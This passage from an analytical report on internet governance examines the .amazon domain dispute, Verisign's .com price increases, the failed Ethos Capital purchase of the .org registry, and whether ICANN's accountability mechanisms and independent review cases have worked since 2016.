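In March 2019, the Board gave the two sides four more weeks. They did not reach an agreement, and on April 17 Amazon submitted its own proposal. ACTO objected that the proposed joint steering committee could only make suggestions and that the proposal did not protect the names of cities, rivers, animals and plants.

The Board accepted the proposal on May 15. It found no public policy reason to stop the applications and thought seven years was long enough to reach a settlement, according to ICANN's *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns* (2019).

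The Board did not regard this as rejecting GAC advice, which would have required a 60% vote and more talks with the GAC. It reasoned that the GAC had advised it in 2017 to facilitate negotiations, and that its chief executive had done so for over a year. The wording of the advice supports this reading, but the GAC had wanted a solution that both sides accepted, and the Board approved one that only Amazon had accepted.

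Colombia asked for reconsideration and lost. That November, Brazil asked the GAC to call for an independent mediator. The European Commission, China, Switzerland, Portugal and Belgium favoured further efforts to reach an agreement, but the United States and Israel opposed any more advice. The United States had let consensus advice through in 2013 despite holding the same view of geographic names, but it was now willing to act on that view and could block such advice.

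Murphy (2022), in *Amazon governments not playing ball with Amazon's .amazon*, reported that ACTO still rejected the outcome more than two years later. In an earlier article, he noted that Amazon hired a former head of NTIA as a consultant at about the time the American position changed, but he gave no evidence that the hiring caused the change.

### What the governments received

Amazon signed contracts for the three domains on December 19, 2019, and they entered the root zone at the end of May 2020. Each contract contains commitments to ACTO, according to BTW Media. The details below come from Amazon's *Proposed Public Interest Commitment* for the Chinese-script domain.

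| Commitment | Limits |
|---|---|
| Amazon will not use names that have a primary and well-recognised significance to the region's culture and heritage | The naming policy defines culture and heritage narrowly |
| ACTO and its eight members can have nine names | They must be for non-commercial use, and Amazon registers them in its own name and controls the servers |
| Amazon will permanently block up to 1,500 more names | ACTO had two years to submit them, and Amazon could reject names that did not fit the policy |
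| ACTO and its members can bring complaints to a dispute panel | Nobody else can bring a complaint under these commitments |

ACTO gets very little say in governing the domain, although the document describes the arrangement as "sharing the use and governance" of it. For example, Peru could use its name for a page about the rainforest, but not to sell tickets to a national park or to disparage Amazon. The company can also suspend a name if its use appears to break the policy.

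The policy's definition of culture and heritage covers the names of indigenous groups, national symbols, and six terms, such as "forest" and "river", in four languages. It does not appear to cover manaus.amazon, even though Manaus is a large Brazilian city in the region. Murphy suggested that ACTO might be able to solve this by putting such names on its list of 1,500. But the same definition applies to that list, so ACTO's complaint seems justified.

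In August 2020, ACTO asked for broader protection and a binding agreement on the steering committee. Amazon kept to its existing terms. In December 2021, with the deadline for submitting names approaching, ACTO declined to choose any. Its members said they had not consented to the contract and were not bound by it. Declining was consistent with that position, but it gave up protection they could have had. Amazon's promise not to use culturally significant names does not depend on ACTO's list.

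Amazon began using .amazon in 2021 with six addresses, including kindle.amazon and prime.amazon, which redirected visitors to amazon.com. In June 2022 it still had only a handful, which worked the same way. BTW Media found no published dispute ruling or enforcement action over the commitments to ACTO by the end of July 2026.

### Who had the better claim

Amazon's best argument was that no law gave any state a right to the word "Amazon" and that the Guidebook did not list it among the names requiring consent. Applicants need to rely on published rules. But the same published rules allowed governments to object to unlisted names, and Amazon had no legal right to the domain either.

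The governments' best argument was that a top-level domain is more exclusive than a trademark. A bookshop and a ferry company can both call themselves Amazon if customers are unlikely to confuse them, but there can be only one .amazon. ICANN gave one company worldwide use of a name that eight countries regard as part of their shared heritage. Zaluar said the governments had no complaint about amazon.com, but compared the new domain to "a whole continent of cyberspace".

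That comparison exaggerates what the region lost, at least so far. A few addresses that redirect to a shop do not stop anyone from writing about the rainforest, and Amazon had agreed not to oppose .amazonia or .amazonas. The redirects also fall well short of the "significant opportunity to innovate" that the company described to the panel. Both sides seem to have cared more about controlling the name than about any immediate use for it.

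It is also unclear how well the governments represented the region's people. Brazil pointed to debates in its Congress and a petition with thousands of signatures, according to Domain Incite. But the International Chamber of Commerce's expert noted that no indigenous or environmental group had voiced its own opposition to the applications, although such groups must have known about them. In 2019, two legal scholars at British universities raised human rights concerns with the Board, which decided that it had already considered the issues.

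ICANN had set up the talks between Amazon and the governments, with no separate place for local communities. Zaluar proposed in November 2019 that a mediator seek those communities' views, which suggests the negotiations still lacked them after two years. The contracts also do not let indigenous peoples bring complaints to the dispute panel themselves. If Amazon used a people's name, that people would have to persuade ACTO or one of its member governments to complain.

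### Power to delay and power to decide

The governments delayed .amazon for years and won some protections, but they did not keep the refusal they had obtained in 2014. They might have kept it if they had given the GAC the kind of evidence Matz described. The GAC must now explain its advice, which may help governments as well as applicants, because well-reasoned advice is more likely to survive a review.

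Amazon benefited from being able to wait eight years and pay for a long legal fight. A small company could rely on the same ruling about independent judgement, but might run out of money before it received a domain.

The panel had more influence than its formal powers suggest. The Board considered its recommendation non-binding, according to BTW Media, but reopened the applications and eventually approved them. Although the panel could make ICANN reconsider a poorly explained decision, it had no way to get the governments to accept the new one. In June 2022, Brazil was still telling the GAC that the award of .amazon violated the "sovereign rights of the Amazon peoples".

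## Prices for .com and the attempted sale of .org

Unlike Amazon, which fought ICANN over a name it wanted for itself, most registries sell names to the public. Some of their customers complain that ICANN's contracts let registries charge too much. Consensus policies cannot set prices, so any limit has to come from ICANN's negotiations with the registry. If registries have captured ICANN, the evidence is likely to appear in these contracts.

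### Why .com customers stay

Suppose a bakery has used a .com address for ten years. It can move to a cheaper registrar, but the new registrar must also pay Verisign's wholesale fee. To avoid that fee, the bakery would have to give up its .com address, reprint its packaging and hope its customers followed.

Verisign had 156.7 million .com names in September 2024, nearly eight times as many as the next largest top-level domain, China's .cn. Its operating margin in 2025 was 68%, according to Domain Name Wire (2026). TurnCommerce, which owns a registrar, told ICANN that Tucows had publicly offered to run .com for less than $3 a name. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, estimated in *A Call for .Com-petition* that $13.45 would be more than triple a fair price. Neither estimate comes from an actual tender, and few companies have run anything as large as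 .com, but a company with real competitors could rarely keep a 68% margin for long.

Verisign does not have to compete for the contract either, because ICANN must renew it unless Verisign commits a serious breach. ICANN says this rule encourages long-term investment, and notes that .com's servers have been available without interruption for more than 27 years. That is a good reason to be cautious about replacing Verisign, but a weaker reason to let it raise its prices.

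### The 2012 freeze and the 2020 increase

The 2006 contract for .com allowed Verisign to raise its price by up to 7% in four years of every six. In 2012 the Commerce Department made Verisign give up those increases before it would approve the contract's renewal. The price stayed at $7.85 for the next six years (CircleID, 2012).

The department reversed this policy in October 2018, under the Trump administration. In *Amendment 35* (2018) to its agreement with Verisign, it reasoned that country-code domains, new generic domains and social media had given .com more competition. (One possible rival, .web, has since gone to Verisign.) The amendment allows Verisign and ICANN to agree to price increases of up to 7% in each of the last four years of every six-year period.

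ICANN published a contract change on January 3, 2020 that gave Verisign the full 7%. Verisign also accepted some duties on abuse and promised ICANN $20 million over five years for security work. ICANN received 9,043 comments before the comment period closed on February 14. Russ Weinstein, an ICANN employee, summarised them in *Staff Report of Public Comment Proceeding* (2020). He found that 95% dealt with the price and that these were "nearly unanimous" in opposing the change or voicing concern. About 20 were neutral or positive.

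ICANN published Weinstein's report on March 26 and signed the amendment the next day (Domain Name Wire, 2020). ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, wrote that he had consulted the Board and considered the comments (ICANN, 2020). He had six weeks to do that after the comments closed, so the decision was less hasty than the one-day gap suggests. But nobody outside ICANN had time to challenge the report's reasoning before ICANN signed the amendment.

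About half of the comments on price complained that ICANN had negotiated in private or bypassed the multistakeholder model. Weinstein replied that the trade press had predicted the change since 2018. Those predictions show that people could have known an increase was coming, but not that they had any say in it.

### Adding up the increases

Four increases of 7% compound to about 31%, an average of 4.6% a year over six years. With each result rounded down to the nearest cent, the cap rises from $7.85 to $8.39, $8.97, $9.59 and finally $10.26.

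Verisign raised the .com price all four times it was allowed to. It froze the price in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, but the price still reached $10.26 on September 1, 2024, before the cycle ended. If all 156.7 million names renewed at that price, the $2.41 added by the four increases would bring in about $378 million a year, compared with payments to ICANN of $4 million a year.

The second cycle has begun. Verisign (2026) announced in April that the price would rise to $10.97 on November 1, and Polora's *Who gets paid every time someone renews a .com address?* (2026) lists that as the current fee. Three more increases would bring the price to $13.42 by the end of the cycle in 2030, 71% above the frozen price.

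### Which limits come from Washington

The US agreement and ICANN's contract were both due for renewal in November 2024. The two now overlap:

| Subject | US agreement with Verisign | ICANN's contract with Verisign |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Permits increases of up to 7% in four years of every six | Contains the same limit, which Verisign and ICANN cannot loosen without the Commerce Department |
| Selling .com names to the public | Bars Verisign from owning a .com registrar | Contains the same ban |
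| Renewal | Automatic every six years unless the department gives notice | Guaranteed unless Verisign commits a serious breach |
| Abuse and security | No equivalent duties in the 2018 amendment | Verisign must act on abuse and report serious security incidents within 72 hours |
| Fees to ICANN | None | 25 cents per transaction and $25,000 a year, adjustable for inflation |

By 2024, both progressive groups and Republican lawmakers were questioning Verisign's prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden to Renew .Com Contract With Verisign Amid Pricing Scrutiny* (2024). In August, NTIA (2024) told Verisign that it intended to renew the agreement but wanted to discuss pricing. The talks failed. In *The .com Cooperative Agreement* (2024), NTIA said that lower prices would be best for the public but that it could not change the terms without Verisign's consent.

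NTIA had little to bargain with. If it had let the agreement lapse, Verisign would have kept .com under its contract with ICANN and escaped the government's restrictions. NTIA warned that prices could then go higher. Leaving would therefore have hurt customers more than Verisign, and NTIA had announced that it planned to stay.

ICANN renewed its own contract the same week, with the price terms unchanged. Its Board paper, *Renewal of .COM Registry Agreement 2024* (2024), explains that the cap follows the Commerce Department's rules and that ICANN is not a price regulator. NTIA says it has no authority to set .com prices. Verisign therefore chooses the price up to the cap, and neither ICANN nor NTIA accepts responsibility for judging whether that price is fair.

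### The .org price cap

The registry for .org is Public Interest Registry (PIR), a nonprofit that the Internet Society created after winning a competitive tender in 2002. Charities and other noncommercial groups are the domain's best-known users. Until 2019, PIR's contract with ICANN limited its price increases to 10% a year.

ICANN removed that cap when it renewed the contract in June 2019. More than 3,300 people and groups had commented, and 98.1% of the comments opposed the new terms, according to a 2020 letter to ICANN's Board from Zak Muscovitch of the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain name investors. ICANN could point out that almost no other generic domain had a cap, but most of those domains were new and their customers had signed up knowing that prices were unregulated, whereas many charities had used .org addresses for decades.

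ICANN gave up a limit in its own contract. The US government had no part in this decision, so ICANN was not deferring to a regulator.

### Ethos Capital's bid

On November 13, 2019, less than five months later, the Internet Society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion, according to Digital Watch's *The .org controversy*. That was about $108 for each of .org's 10.5 million names, and twelve times PIR's 2018 revenue.

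PIR would have become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay, nearly four times its yearly revenue. It had been giving away about half of its revenue, mostly to the Internet Society, and could have put that money towards the loan instead. But the new owners would also have wanted a return, and the contract no longer limited what they could charge.

Ethos had ties to former ICANN officials. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016, advised the firm, and Nora Abusitta-Ouri, a former ICANN vice-president, was one of its executives. Ethos's founder, Erik Brooks, had led the purchase of Donuts, a large registry company, while at an earlier firm. Donuts then hired Akram Atallah, the ICANN executive who had testified in the .amazon case. These connections made the deal look arranged because ICANN had removed the price cap only months before, but they do not show that anyone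 at ICANN removed it to benefit Ethos.

PIR needed ICANN's consent to the change of control, and PIR's contracts barred ICANN from withholding it unreasonably. ICANN asked for more information three times, and the two sides extended the deadline five times. Protesters brought a petition to ICANN's Los Angeles offices in January 2020, and the Board held a public forum on the sale in March.

To answer the critics, PIR and Ethos offered to write several promises into the .org contract:

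- a formula limiting price increases until June 2027
- a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and the use of customers' data
- a fund for projects that would benefit .org users

ICANN's Board did not trust the council to be independent. PIR's board would have had to approve the council's members, so they might be "captured by or beholden to" the new owners. ICANN would also have had to enforce the promises, taking over a role that PIR's nonprofit structure already served.

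### The attorney general's letter

California's attorney general can take ICANN to court if it departs from its stated purposes. Xavier Becerra, then attorney general, demanded documents about the sale in January 2020. In a letter on April 15, he urged ICANN to reject the sale. He objected to the debt, the secrecy about Ethos's investors and plans, and the loss of the nonprofit character that had led ICANN to choose PIR. He also promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect the nonprofit community.

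The Board refused its consent on April 30. Its reasons, in *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), overlap heavily with Becerra's. The Board added that Ethos had never run a registry, that investors might take money out of PIR or sell it early, and that Pennsylvania, where PIR is incorporated, had not yet approved the conversion. The Internet Society expected a $1 billion endowment from the sale, but the Board did not treat this as relevant.

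Ethos said the refusal "sets a dangerous precedent", as Murphy reported in *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout* (2020). The Internet Society complained that ICANN had behaved like a regulator. It had a point, because the Board had judged a buyer's finances, motives and likely treatment of customers, which is much of what a regulator does. But PIR had agreed to a contract that required ICANN's consent, and that requirement would mean little if ICANN could not consider these factors.

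The Board described the letter as one factor that did not determine the outcome by itself. ICANN had sent PIR two more sets of questions on April 3, so it had doubts before the letter arrived. It could still have approved the sale with conditions, but the letter made approval much riskier. Domain Name Wire (2020) suggested that ICANN may have weighed the risk of a lawsuit from Ethos against the risk of a fight with Becerra.

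The case also complicates Brazil's complaint about American jurisdiction. An official elected only by Californians helped decide the future of a domain that charities use all over the world. He used that power to protect the charities, but few of the people who run them could vote in his election.

The refusal left .org without a price cap, because the promised formula depended on the sale. PIR's customers now rely on its nonprofit mission to keep prices down.

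### Testing the capture explanation

ICANN gave both registries what they wanted on prices, despite receiving more than 12,000 comments, most of them hostile. This is consistent with the theory that registries have captured ICANN, but also with other explanations.

ICANN says it leaves prices to competition authorities. The 2012 price freeze supports this, because ICANN adopted it even though it cost Verisign a great deal of money. The 2020 increase supports it less. The Internet Commerce Association argued in its *Comment of the ICA on Proposed Amendment 3* (2020) that ICANN had promised in 2016 only to negotiate in good faith over changes needed to match the US agreement, and that the government had then permitted an increase without requiring one. Weinstein quoted this argument but replied only that ICANN defers to the Commerce Department. The association seems right that ICANN could have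 asked for a smaller increase. Deference does not explain the .org decision at all, but a belief that registries should set their own prices might.

The comments are also a poor measure of public opinion. The association and several registrars gave their members and customers forms that generated comments, and almost 2,000 of the .com comments had the same subject line, according to Murphy's *9,000 people tell ICANN they don't want .com price increases* (2020). When the .com contract came up for renewal in 2024 on the same price terms, ICANN received 28 comments. People may have concluded that commenting was pointless, but the drop also suggests that the campaign produced much of the earlier total. Still, a form letter can make a sound argument, and ICANN had invited people to comment.

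Domain investors had much more at stake than most customers. The latest increase of 71 cents costs an investor with 10,000 names $7,100 a year and the bakery less than a dollar. Low wholesale prices also make it cheaper to hold unused names that other people might want. Some commenters accepted the increase for reasons like this, and ICANN's Business Constituency had no practical objection to increases averaging about 4.5% a year. The ALAC, the users' committee, welcomed Verisign's money and its commitments on abuse.

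Verisign argues that a cap on wholesale prices may not help the public, since registrars can keep the savings. GoDaddy's renewal price for .com had reached $17.99 by 2020, though the wholesale price had not changed for eight years. Murphy reported in *More Verisign bitchiness as .com price rise revealed* (2026) that Verisign's chief executive, Jim Bidzos, complained again in April 2026 that registrars can charge whatever they like. But customers who think their registrar charges too much can move their .com names to another one, while the only way to leave Verisign is to give up the names.

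The registrars' opposition in 2020 also suggests that ICANN is not run by one united industry. If anyone had captured ICANN on prices, it was the registries alone. ICANN also had no obvious financial motive to allow higher prices. The .com domain provided about $38 million of its funding in the 2024 financial year, but ICANN charges by the transaction, so it earns nothing extra when Verisign raises its price. The $20 million was an exception, and some commenters called it a payoff. ICANN denied that it was connected with the price.

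Fear of lawsuits may explain ICANN's decisions better than capture does. Verisign had already sued ICANN over Site Finder, and could have accused it of negotiating in bad faith if ICANN had refused any price increase. Ordinary customers could make no comparable threat. In the .org sale, Becerra could sue on their behalf, and ICANN refused the deal. If so, registries usually win because they have contracts to enforce, but they can lose when someone with legal power opposes them.

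Records of the 2020 negotiations would help separate these explanations. If ICANN's staff asked for smaller increases and Verisign refused, that would suggest ICANN had weak bargaining power. If they never raised the subject, they were either deferring to the government or favouring Verisign, and their internal messages might show which. Drafts that linked the $20 million to the price would be much stronger evidence of capture. For .org, any draft decisions from before April 15 would be most useful, because a plan to approve the sale would show that Becerra's letter changed the result.

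An independent study of Verisign's costs would show whether customers are overpaying, and by how much, but not why ICANN allows it. The clearest test of ICANN's motives would come if the US agreement ended, because ICANN could no longer say it was following the Commerce Department's rules and would have to decide for itself whether to keep the cap on .com prices.

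## Whether ICANN's formal checks have worked since 2016

The Empowered Community used none of its powers in the disputes over .com prices and the sale of .org. It cannot reject a registry's contract. It could have asked the Board to reconsider, or brought an Independent Review Process (IRP) case if it thought ICANN had broken its own rules, but it did neither. Critics of the 2016 settlement see this as a sign that the new checks have little effect in practice.

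### Approvals that nobody opposed

Most of the Empowered Community's work is uneventful. It confirms new directors, and new budgets and plans usually go ahead without a petition. It also approved changes to the fundamental bylaws in 2023, according to BTW Media, and again on July 3, 2026.

The July 2026 changes concerned the oversight of IANA's work on names. Speakers explained them at a public forum in Seville on June 11, which ICANN (2026) transcribed:

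- Members of the Customer Standing Committee can now have alternates. The committee has four members and needs all of them for a quorum.
- Reviews of the committee's own effectiveness take place every five years instead of every three.
- The five years between reviews of IANA's naming work now run from the delivery of the previous review's final report. They used to run from the start of that review, which left only about three and a half years to act on it.

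Four Decisional Participants approved the changes, one more than required, and the GAC abstained. Only two people spoke from the floor at the forum, one to praise the process and the other to ask whether the alternates might rotate too often.

This part of the system works. According to ICANN, the new timing came out of the second IANA naming review, whose recommendations the Board approved in September 2025. It was in the bylaws ten months later. But the approvals are little evidence of whether the Empowered Community can restrain a Board that disagrees with it, because ICANN's participants had proposed these changes and the public comments had given the Board no reason to alter the text.

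### The petition of June 2025

ICANN's bylaws require an accountability and transparency review at least every five years. The third review team delivered its report in May 2020. The Board postponed the fourth review in 2024 and again in May 2025, the second time without setting a new date. The Board wanted the community to examine the whole review system first, an exercise that became known as the "review of reviews".

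On June 19, 2025, the ALAC petitioned for a community request that the Board reconsider. According to *ICANN's mighty overlord flexes on transparency* (Murphy, 2025), no Decisional Participant had tried this since the transition. The ALAC accused the Board of breaching the bylaws and "usurping" the community's role. It had 21 days to find one other participant to support the petition. Murphy thought the GAC was its most natural ally.

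The ccNSO, which represents country-code operators, declined to support the request on July 9. Its chair, Alejandra Reynoso, explained why in a letter to the ALAC, *Decision whether to support ALAC Community Reconsideration Request* (Reynoso, 2025). The ccNSO agreed that the reviews had problems, because they took a long time, the Board and staff were slow to act on them, and the next one often began before anyone had dealt with the results of the last. It concluded that the community should reconsider the number, scope and frequency of reviews before starting another.

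Nobody else came forward, and the petition ended on July 11, according to the Empowered Community Administration's *Community Reconsideration Termination Notice* (2025).

The ALAC had the better legal argument, because the bylaws set a deadline and the Board had let it pass without amending them. The ccNSO also had a good practical argument, since a fourth team would have examined an organisation that had not finished carrying out the third team's recommendations. The two bodies agreed about the problem but wanted opposite remedies, and a petition to reverse the postponement offered no compromise between them.

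### The pause of 2026

On May 3, 2026, the Board changed the bylaws, which it had not done in 2025. It approved a temporary article suspending ICANN's duty to hold the four kinds of Specific Review. After a public comment period, ICANN's *Standard Bylaws Amendment* (2026) said the text would be updated to provide for regular reports during the pause.

The ALAC petitioned against the amendment on June 1. In ALAC's *Empowered Community Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026), it worked out how long the gaps between reviews could become:

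1. The pause can last up to 24 months, and ICANN then has 90 days' grace, so the next accountability review might not start for 27 months.
2. The review would take about a year, so its recommendations might not appear until September 2029.
3. The last accountability review reported in May 2020, which makes a gap of more than nine years.

By the same reasoning, security reviews would be at least nine years apart, and reviews of the directory of domain name holders would be well over ten years apart. These are worst cases, since the pause could end early, but they are nearly twice the interval set in the bylaws.

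The ALAC also objected that the Board was legalising a breach after committing it. It complained that ICANN had still not properly carried out recommendations from a competition review that finished in 2018, and was giving priority to new top-level domains, which bring in money. Its chair, Jonathan Zuck, asked the other participants for support in an email, *ALAC's Rejection Action Permission* (Zuck, 2026). He suggested that "remaining in breach" might be better than sidestepping the bylaws this way. Critics can still hold ICANN to a duty while it is in breach, but they lose that ability once the duty is suspended.

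All four of the other participants declined to join:

- **The GNSO:** The GNSO Council (2026) voted against by 20 to 0 on June 7. Registries generally supported the amendment. Internet providers had worried about the delays in the past, but the review of reviews was now halfway through, and they feared that a rejection would call its legitimacy into question. Trademark owners and the non-commercial group agreed with some of the ALAC's points but not with the petition.
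- **The ccNSO:** Its council refused on the same day, after hearing from country-code operators. Jordan Carter of auDA was sympathetic to the ALAC's argument in principle, but noted that the ccNSO had "instigated this deferral and review process" itself.
- **The Address Supporting Organization:** It asked the communities around the five regional address registries for their views. No one wrote in support of the petition, the Number Resource Organization reported.
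- **The GAC:** It had not offered support when the deadline passed.

The petition lapsed on June 9. The ALAC had weakened its chances by filing on the last day, which left the other participants about a week to respond. According to GNSO Council minutes, the registrars had no time to form an official position. The ALAC also complained that other participants had dismissed its 2025 petition "without explanation", but this was not true of the ccNSO.

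Roelof Meijer of SIDN, the registry for the Netherlands' .nl domain, thought that leaving ICANN in breach of its bylaws created a legal risk. He also thought the Empowered Community had "ample measures" to correct any later misuse of the amendment, according to comments the ccNSO collected in *Feedback on ALAC's Rejection action petition* (Boswinkel, 2026). His concern about legal risk is reasonable, but his second argument is weaker, because the same bodies would have to act together to use those measures, and the amendment removes the clearest rule they could have relied on.

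A draft from the review of reviews came out in June 2026, and ICANN's *Summary Report* (2026) counted 23 comments on it. *Review of Reviews* (2026), a set of slides from Reviews CCG, the group in charge, proposes an accountability review every five years and a review of ICANN's structure every fifteen, both marked "deferrable". If the final rules let the Board alone decide when to defer them, ICANN could repeat the delays of 2024 and 2025 without breaching its bylaws.

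### Whether the Empowered Community is inert

Rosenzweig argued in 2021, before either petition, that the Empowered Community's design made it ineffective. He disclosed that his consulting company had spent more than eight years working for clients with a commercial or technical stake in keeping the DNS stable. He had also done technical work for Verisign through a third party about eight years earlier. These ties do not obviously explain his conclusions, since two of the decisions he criticised most were in Verisign's favour.

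He gave three reasons for the weakness. The participants have to reach consensus, which he thought was about as likely as consensus at the United Nations. Anyone who benefits from inaction has a strong incentive to block it. And the participants are mostly part-time volunteers who depend on ICANN's staff for administrative and technical help, although the staff are among the people they are meant to scrutinise.

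Rosenzweig overstated the first point, because the rules require support from three or four of the five participants, not all of them. The two petitions also failed before reaching a final vote, because the ALAC could not find even one supporter, so a lower threshold for that vote would not have helped. The 20 GNSO members who voted against the ALAC included privacy advocates, trademark lawyers and registrars, who rarely agree and had no obvious common interest in protecting the Board. They seem to have thought the ALAC was wrong about what to do next.

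This weakness differs from the one Rosenzweig described and is in some ways worse. Reviews take up a lot of volunteers' time, and the bodies that can force ICANN to hold them also have to staff them. When those bodies grow tired of reviews, nobody else can make ICANN hold them.

Some defenders reply that a power can be effective without being used. NTIA said before the transition that it hoped the new powers would rarely be needed, according to BTW Media. A Board that expects a petition may also change its plans before anyone files one. Rosenzweig partly agreed. He compared the powers to impeachment, a last resort, and allowed that their disuse might partly reflect satisfaction with ICANN, but he thought the difficulty of organising a challenge explained more.

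The public record cannot show whether the formal checks deter the Board, because successful deterrence leaves little trace. The Board's promise of regular reports during the pause might be an example of deterrence, but ordinary consultation explains it just as well. The 2025 postponement suggests that the checks did not deter the Board, since it delayed a review its bylaws required even though any participant could petition against the delay. The Board also knew that the ccNSO wanted a pause. The threat of a petition probably restrains the Board when several participants are likely to object, but has little effect when only one is. The ALAC, which speaks for users without contracts or government backing, is the participant most likely to object alone.

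BTW Media suggests holding a public discussion before a petition needs a second supporter. Both of the ALAC's petitions ended before the stage that requires ICANN to hold a forum. An earlier forum would force the other bodies to answer the argument in public, though it would not make a Board decision easier to overturn.

### What claimants won at independent review

Nobody needs allies to bring an IRP case, and outsiders have used the process much more. Sophia Bekele, writing in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, counted "more than a dozen" cases since the application round of 2012. Bekele founded DotConnectAfrica, which won one of those cases and still lost the domain it wanted, so she has a strong interest in how people judge the process. These are the best-known results from her list, together with .web:

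| Dispute | Ruling | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| .africa | Claimant won, 2015 | Another applicant received the domain |
| .inc, .llc and .llp | Claimant won, 2016; ICANN had to pay about $235,000 | The claimant did not receive the domains |
| .amazon | Claimant won, 2017 | The claimant received the domain |
| .web | Claimant won, 2021 | The claimant did not receive the domain |
| Price caps in .org and two other domains | Claimant won on transparency, 2022 | The contracts stayed the same |
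| A Bahraini company's claim | Dismissed, 2026 | The company had been legally dissolved since 2018 |

The table cannot show how often claimants win, because Bekele chose cases that support her argument. ICANN has won others, including one that Booking.com brought over .hotels. The .africa, .inc and .amazon cases also applied rules from before October 2016. The main tests of the present rules are .web and the case about price caps.

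The registrar Namecheap brought the price cap case after ICANN removed the limits on what registries could charge for .org, .info and .biz. The panel found that ICANN had not been open enough about the decision. In January 2023, the Board acknowledged the ruling and told ICANN to reimburse Namecheap, but it treated the panel's recommendations as non-binding. The Board was still considering them in November 2024, according to ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024). ICANN therefore accepts as final a panel's ruling on whether it broke a rule, but decides for itself what to do next.

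Bekele concludes that the process offers no reliable remedy. That is mostly right, but .amazon and .xxx are exceptions. The applicant for .xxx won its review in 2010 and got its domain a year later. Each company was the only applicant for its domain, whereas .africa, .web and the three company endings had rival applicants. A panel that gave one of those domains to the claimant would have taken it from a rival that was not a party to the case, so the panels sent the decisions back to ICANN. This is a sensible limit on arbitrators, but it means that a company with a competitor can spend millions of dollars winning a case against ICANN and get only a second hearing from it.

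### The .web auction

In July 2016, ICANN auctioned .web, which Rosenzweig thought was perhaps the only new domain that could compete with .com and .net. A small company called Nu Dotco won with a $135 million bid, and Afilias, an established registry company, came second.

Before the auction, Verisign had agreed to pay for the domain, and Nu Dotco had agreed to transfer it to Verisign if it won. The other bidders did not know about this agreement, so they did not know they were bidding against the company with the most to lose from a successful rival to .com.

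Afilias complained that the secret agreement broke the rules for applications and auctions. Verisign's answer was that Nu Dotco had remained the applicant throughout and had promised to transfer the domain only later, with ICANN's consent. ICANN avoided deciding who was right:

1. Its staff learned of the agreement shortly after the auction but did not disclose it to Afilias or the other losing bidders.
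2. The Board chose not to examine the complaint in November 2016.
3. In June 2018, the Board again declined to examine it, although it knew that staff were about to move ahead with Nu Dotco's application.

The US Justice Department investigated the deal on competition grounds and closed its investigation in January 2018 without taking action. Afilias began an IRP case that November.

The panel ruled in May 2021 that ICANN's staff and Board had violated its articles and bylaws. ICANN had admitted that the questions about Nu Dotco and Verisign were serious but had not answered them. Rosenzweig quotes the panel's finding that ICANN had taken contradictory positions that "at least in appearance undermine the impartiality of its processes". ICANN had to pay more than $1.1 million in panel costs and $450,000 for Afilias's legal fees in an earlier emergency hearing. But the panel did not disqualify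 Nu Dotco or award .web to Afilias. It left ICANN to decide first whether the agreement had broken the rules.

The Board took nearly two years to decide, in April 2023, that the agreement had not broken the rules and that Nu Dotco's application could go ahead. Afilias, by then called Altanovo, brought a second IRP case. In CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, Bekele reports that ICANN argued the panel had no authority to order the steps that would have given Altanovo the domain. Altanovo withdrew the case in July 2026, which left .web with Verisign ten years after the auction.

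The first ruling did make the Board answer a complaint that it had avoided for almost five years. The answer favoured the same company as before. It may have been right, but a panel had already questioned the Board's impartiality in the dispute, and no second panel ruled on the Board's reasoning. Customers might have wanted a .web that competed with .com, but an IRP panel can decide only whether ICANN followed its rules, and the auction rules did not stop the owner of .com from running .web.

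### A win without .africa

DotConnectAfrica's case is older, but the courts tested it more fully. The two applicants for .africa in 2012 were DotConnectAfrica and a South African registry backed by the African Union. The GAC advised ICANN by consensus to reject DotConnectAfrica's application, and the Board did so in 2013.

In July 2015, an IRP panel recommended that ICANN let DotConnectAfrica's application continue. It found that the Board had acted inconsistently with ICANN's articles and bylaws, largely by accepting the GAC's advice without looking into it. The panel that later decided the .amazon case took much the same view.

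ICANN did so, and the application failed at the next step. The rules for the round required applicants for a continent's name to have the support of at least 60% of the continent's national governments, and ICANN's evaluators decided that DotConnectAfrica did not. The South African registry had already signed its contract with ICANN in March 2014, more than a year before the panel's ruling, and .africa entered the root zone in February 2017.

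DotConnectAfrica had meanwhile sued ICANN in California, accusing it of running the evaluation unfairly. Bekele says that documents from the case revealed misconduct by ICANN's staff, but no court decided whether that was true. ICANN had required applicants to promise not to sue, and DotConnectAfrica had told the IRP panel that independent review was therefore its only remedy. A Los Angeles court ruled in 2019 that DotConnectAfrica had benefited from that argument and so could not now take the opposite position by suing. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021.

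This ordinary legal principle is meant to stop people from telling different stories to different tribunals. Bekele objects that her lawyers told the panel the truth as they understood it. Her complaint has some force, since ICANN wrote the promise not to sue and then benefited when the claimant took it seriously. But the case does not show that DotConnectAfrica deserved the domain. Most African governments supported its rival, and a fairer process might well have had the same result.

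The current rules would help a similar applicant in one way, by letting a panel examine the staff's conduct as well as the Board's. In 2015, a panel could examine only the Board's conduct. Even under the current rules, a panel could not award the domain.

### The breakdown of AFRINIC

The worst institutional failure since 2016 happened at AFRINIC, which these checks barely reach. AFRINIC is the regional address registry for Africa, a membership organisation incorporated in Mauritius. The Empowered Community has no power over it, and the IRP excludes disputes about internet addresses.

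The trouble began with a dispute over who could use African addresses. Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles, held more than six million of them and leased many to customers elsewhere. Its chief executive, Lu Heng, has since become a prominent critic of ICANN's model. In 2021 AFRINIC moved to take the addresses back, saying the company was not using them for the purposes it had declared. Cloud Innovation denied breaking any rule and went to court in Mauritius.

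In July 2021, while the company pursued a claim for damages, the Supreme Court of Mauritius froze AFRINIC's bank accounts, which made it hard for the registry to pay its staff. The freeze lasted only a few months, but more lawsuits followed, and some delayed elections to AFRINIC's board. By the end of 2022, the registry had no working board and no chief executive. In September 2023, the court put it into receivership and instructed the receiver to organise an election.

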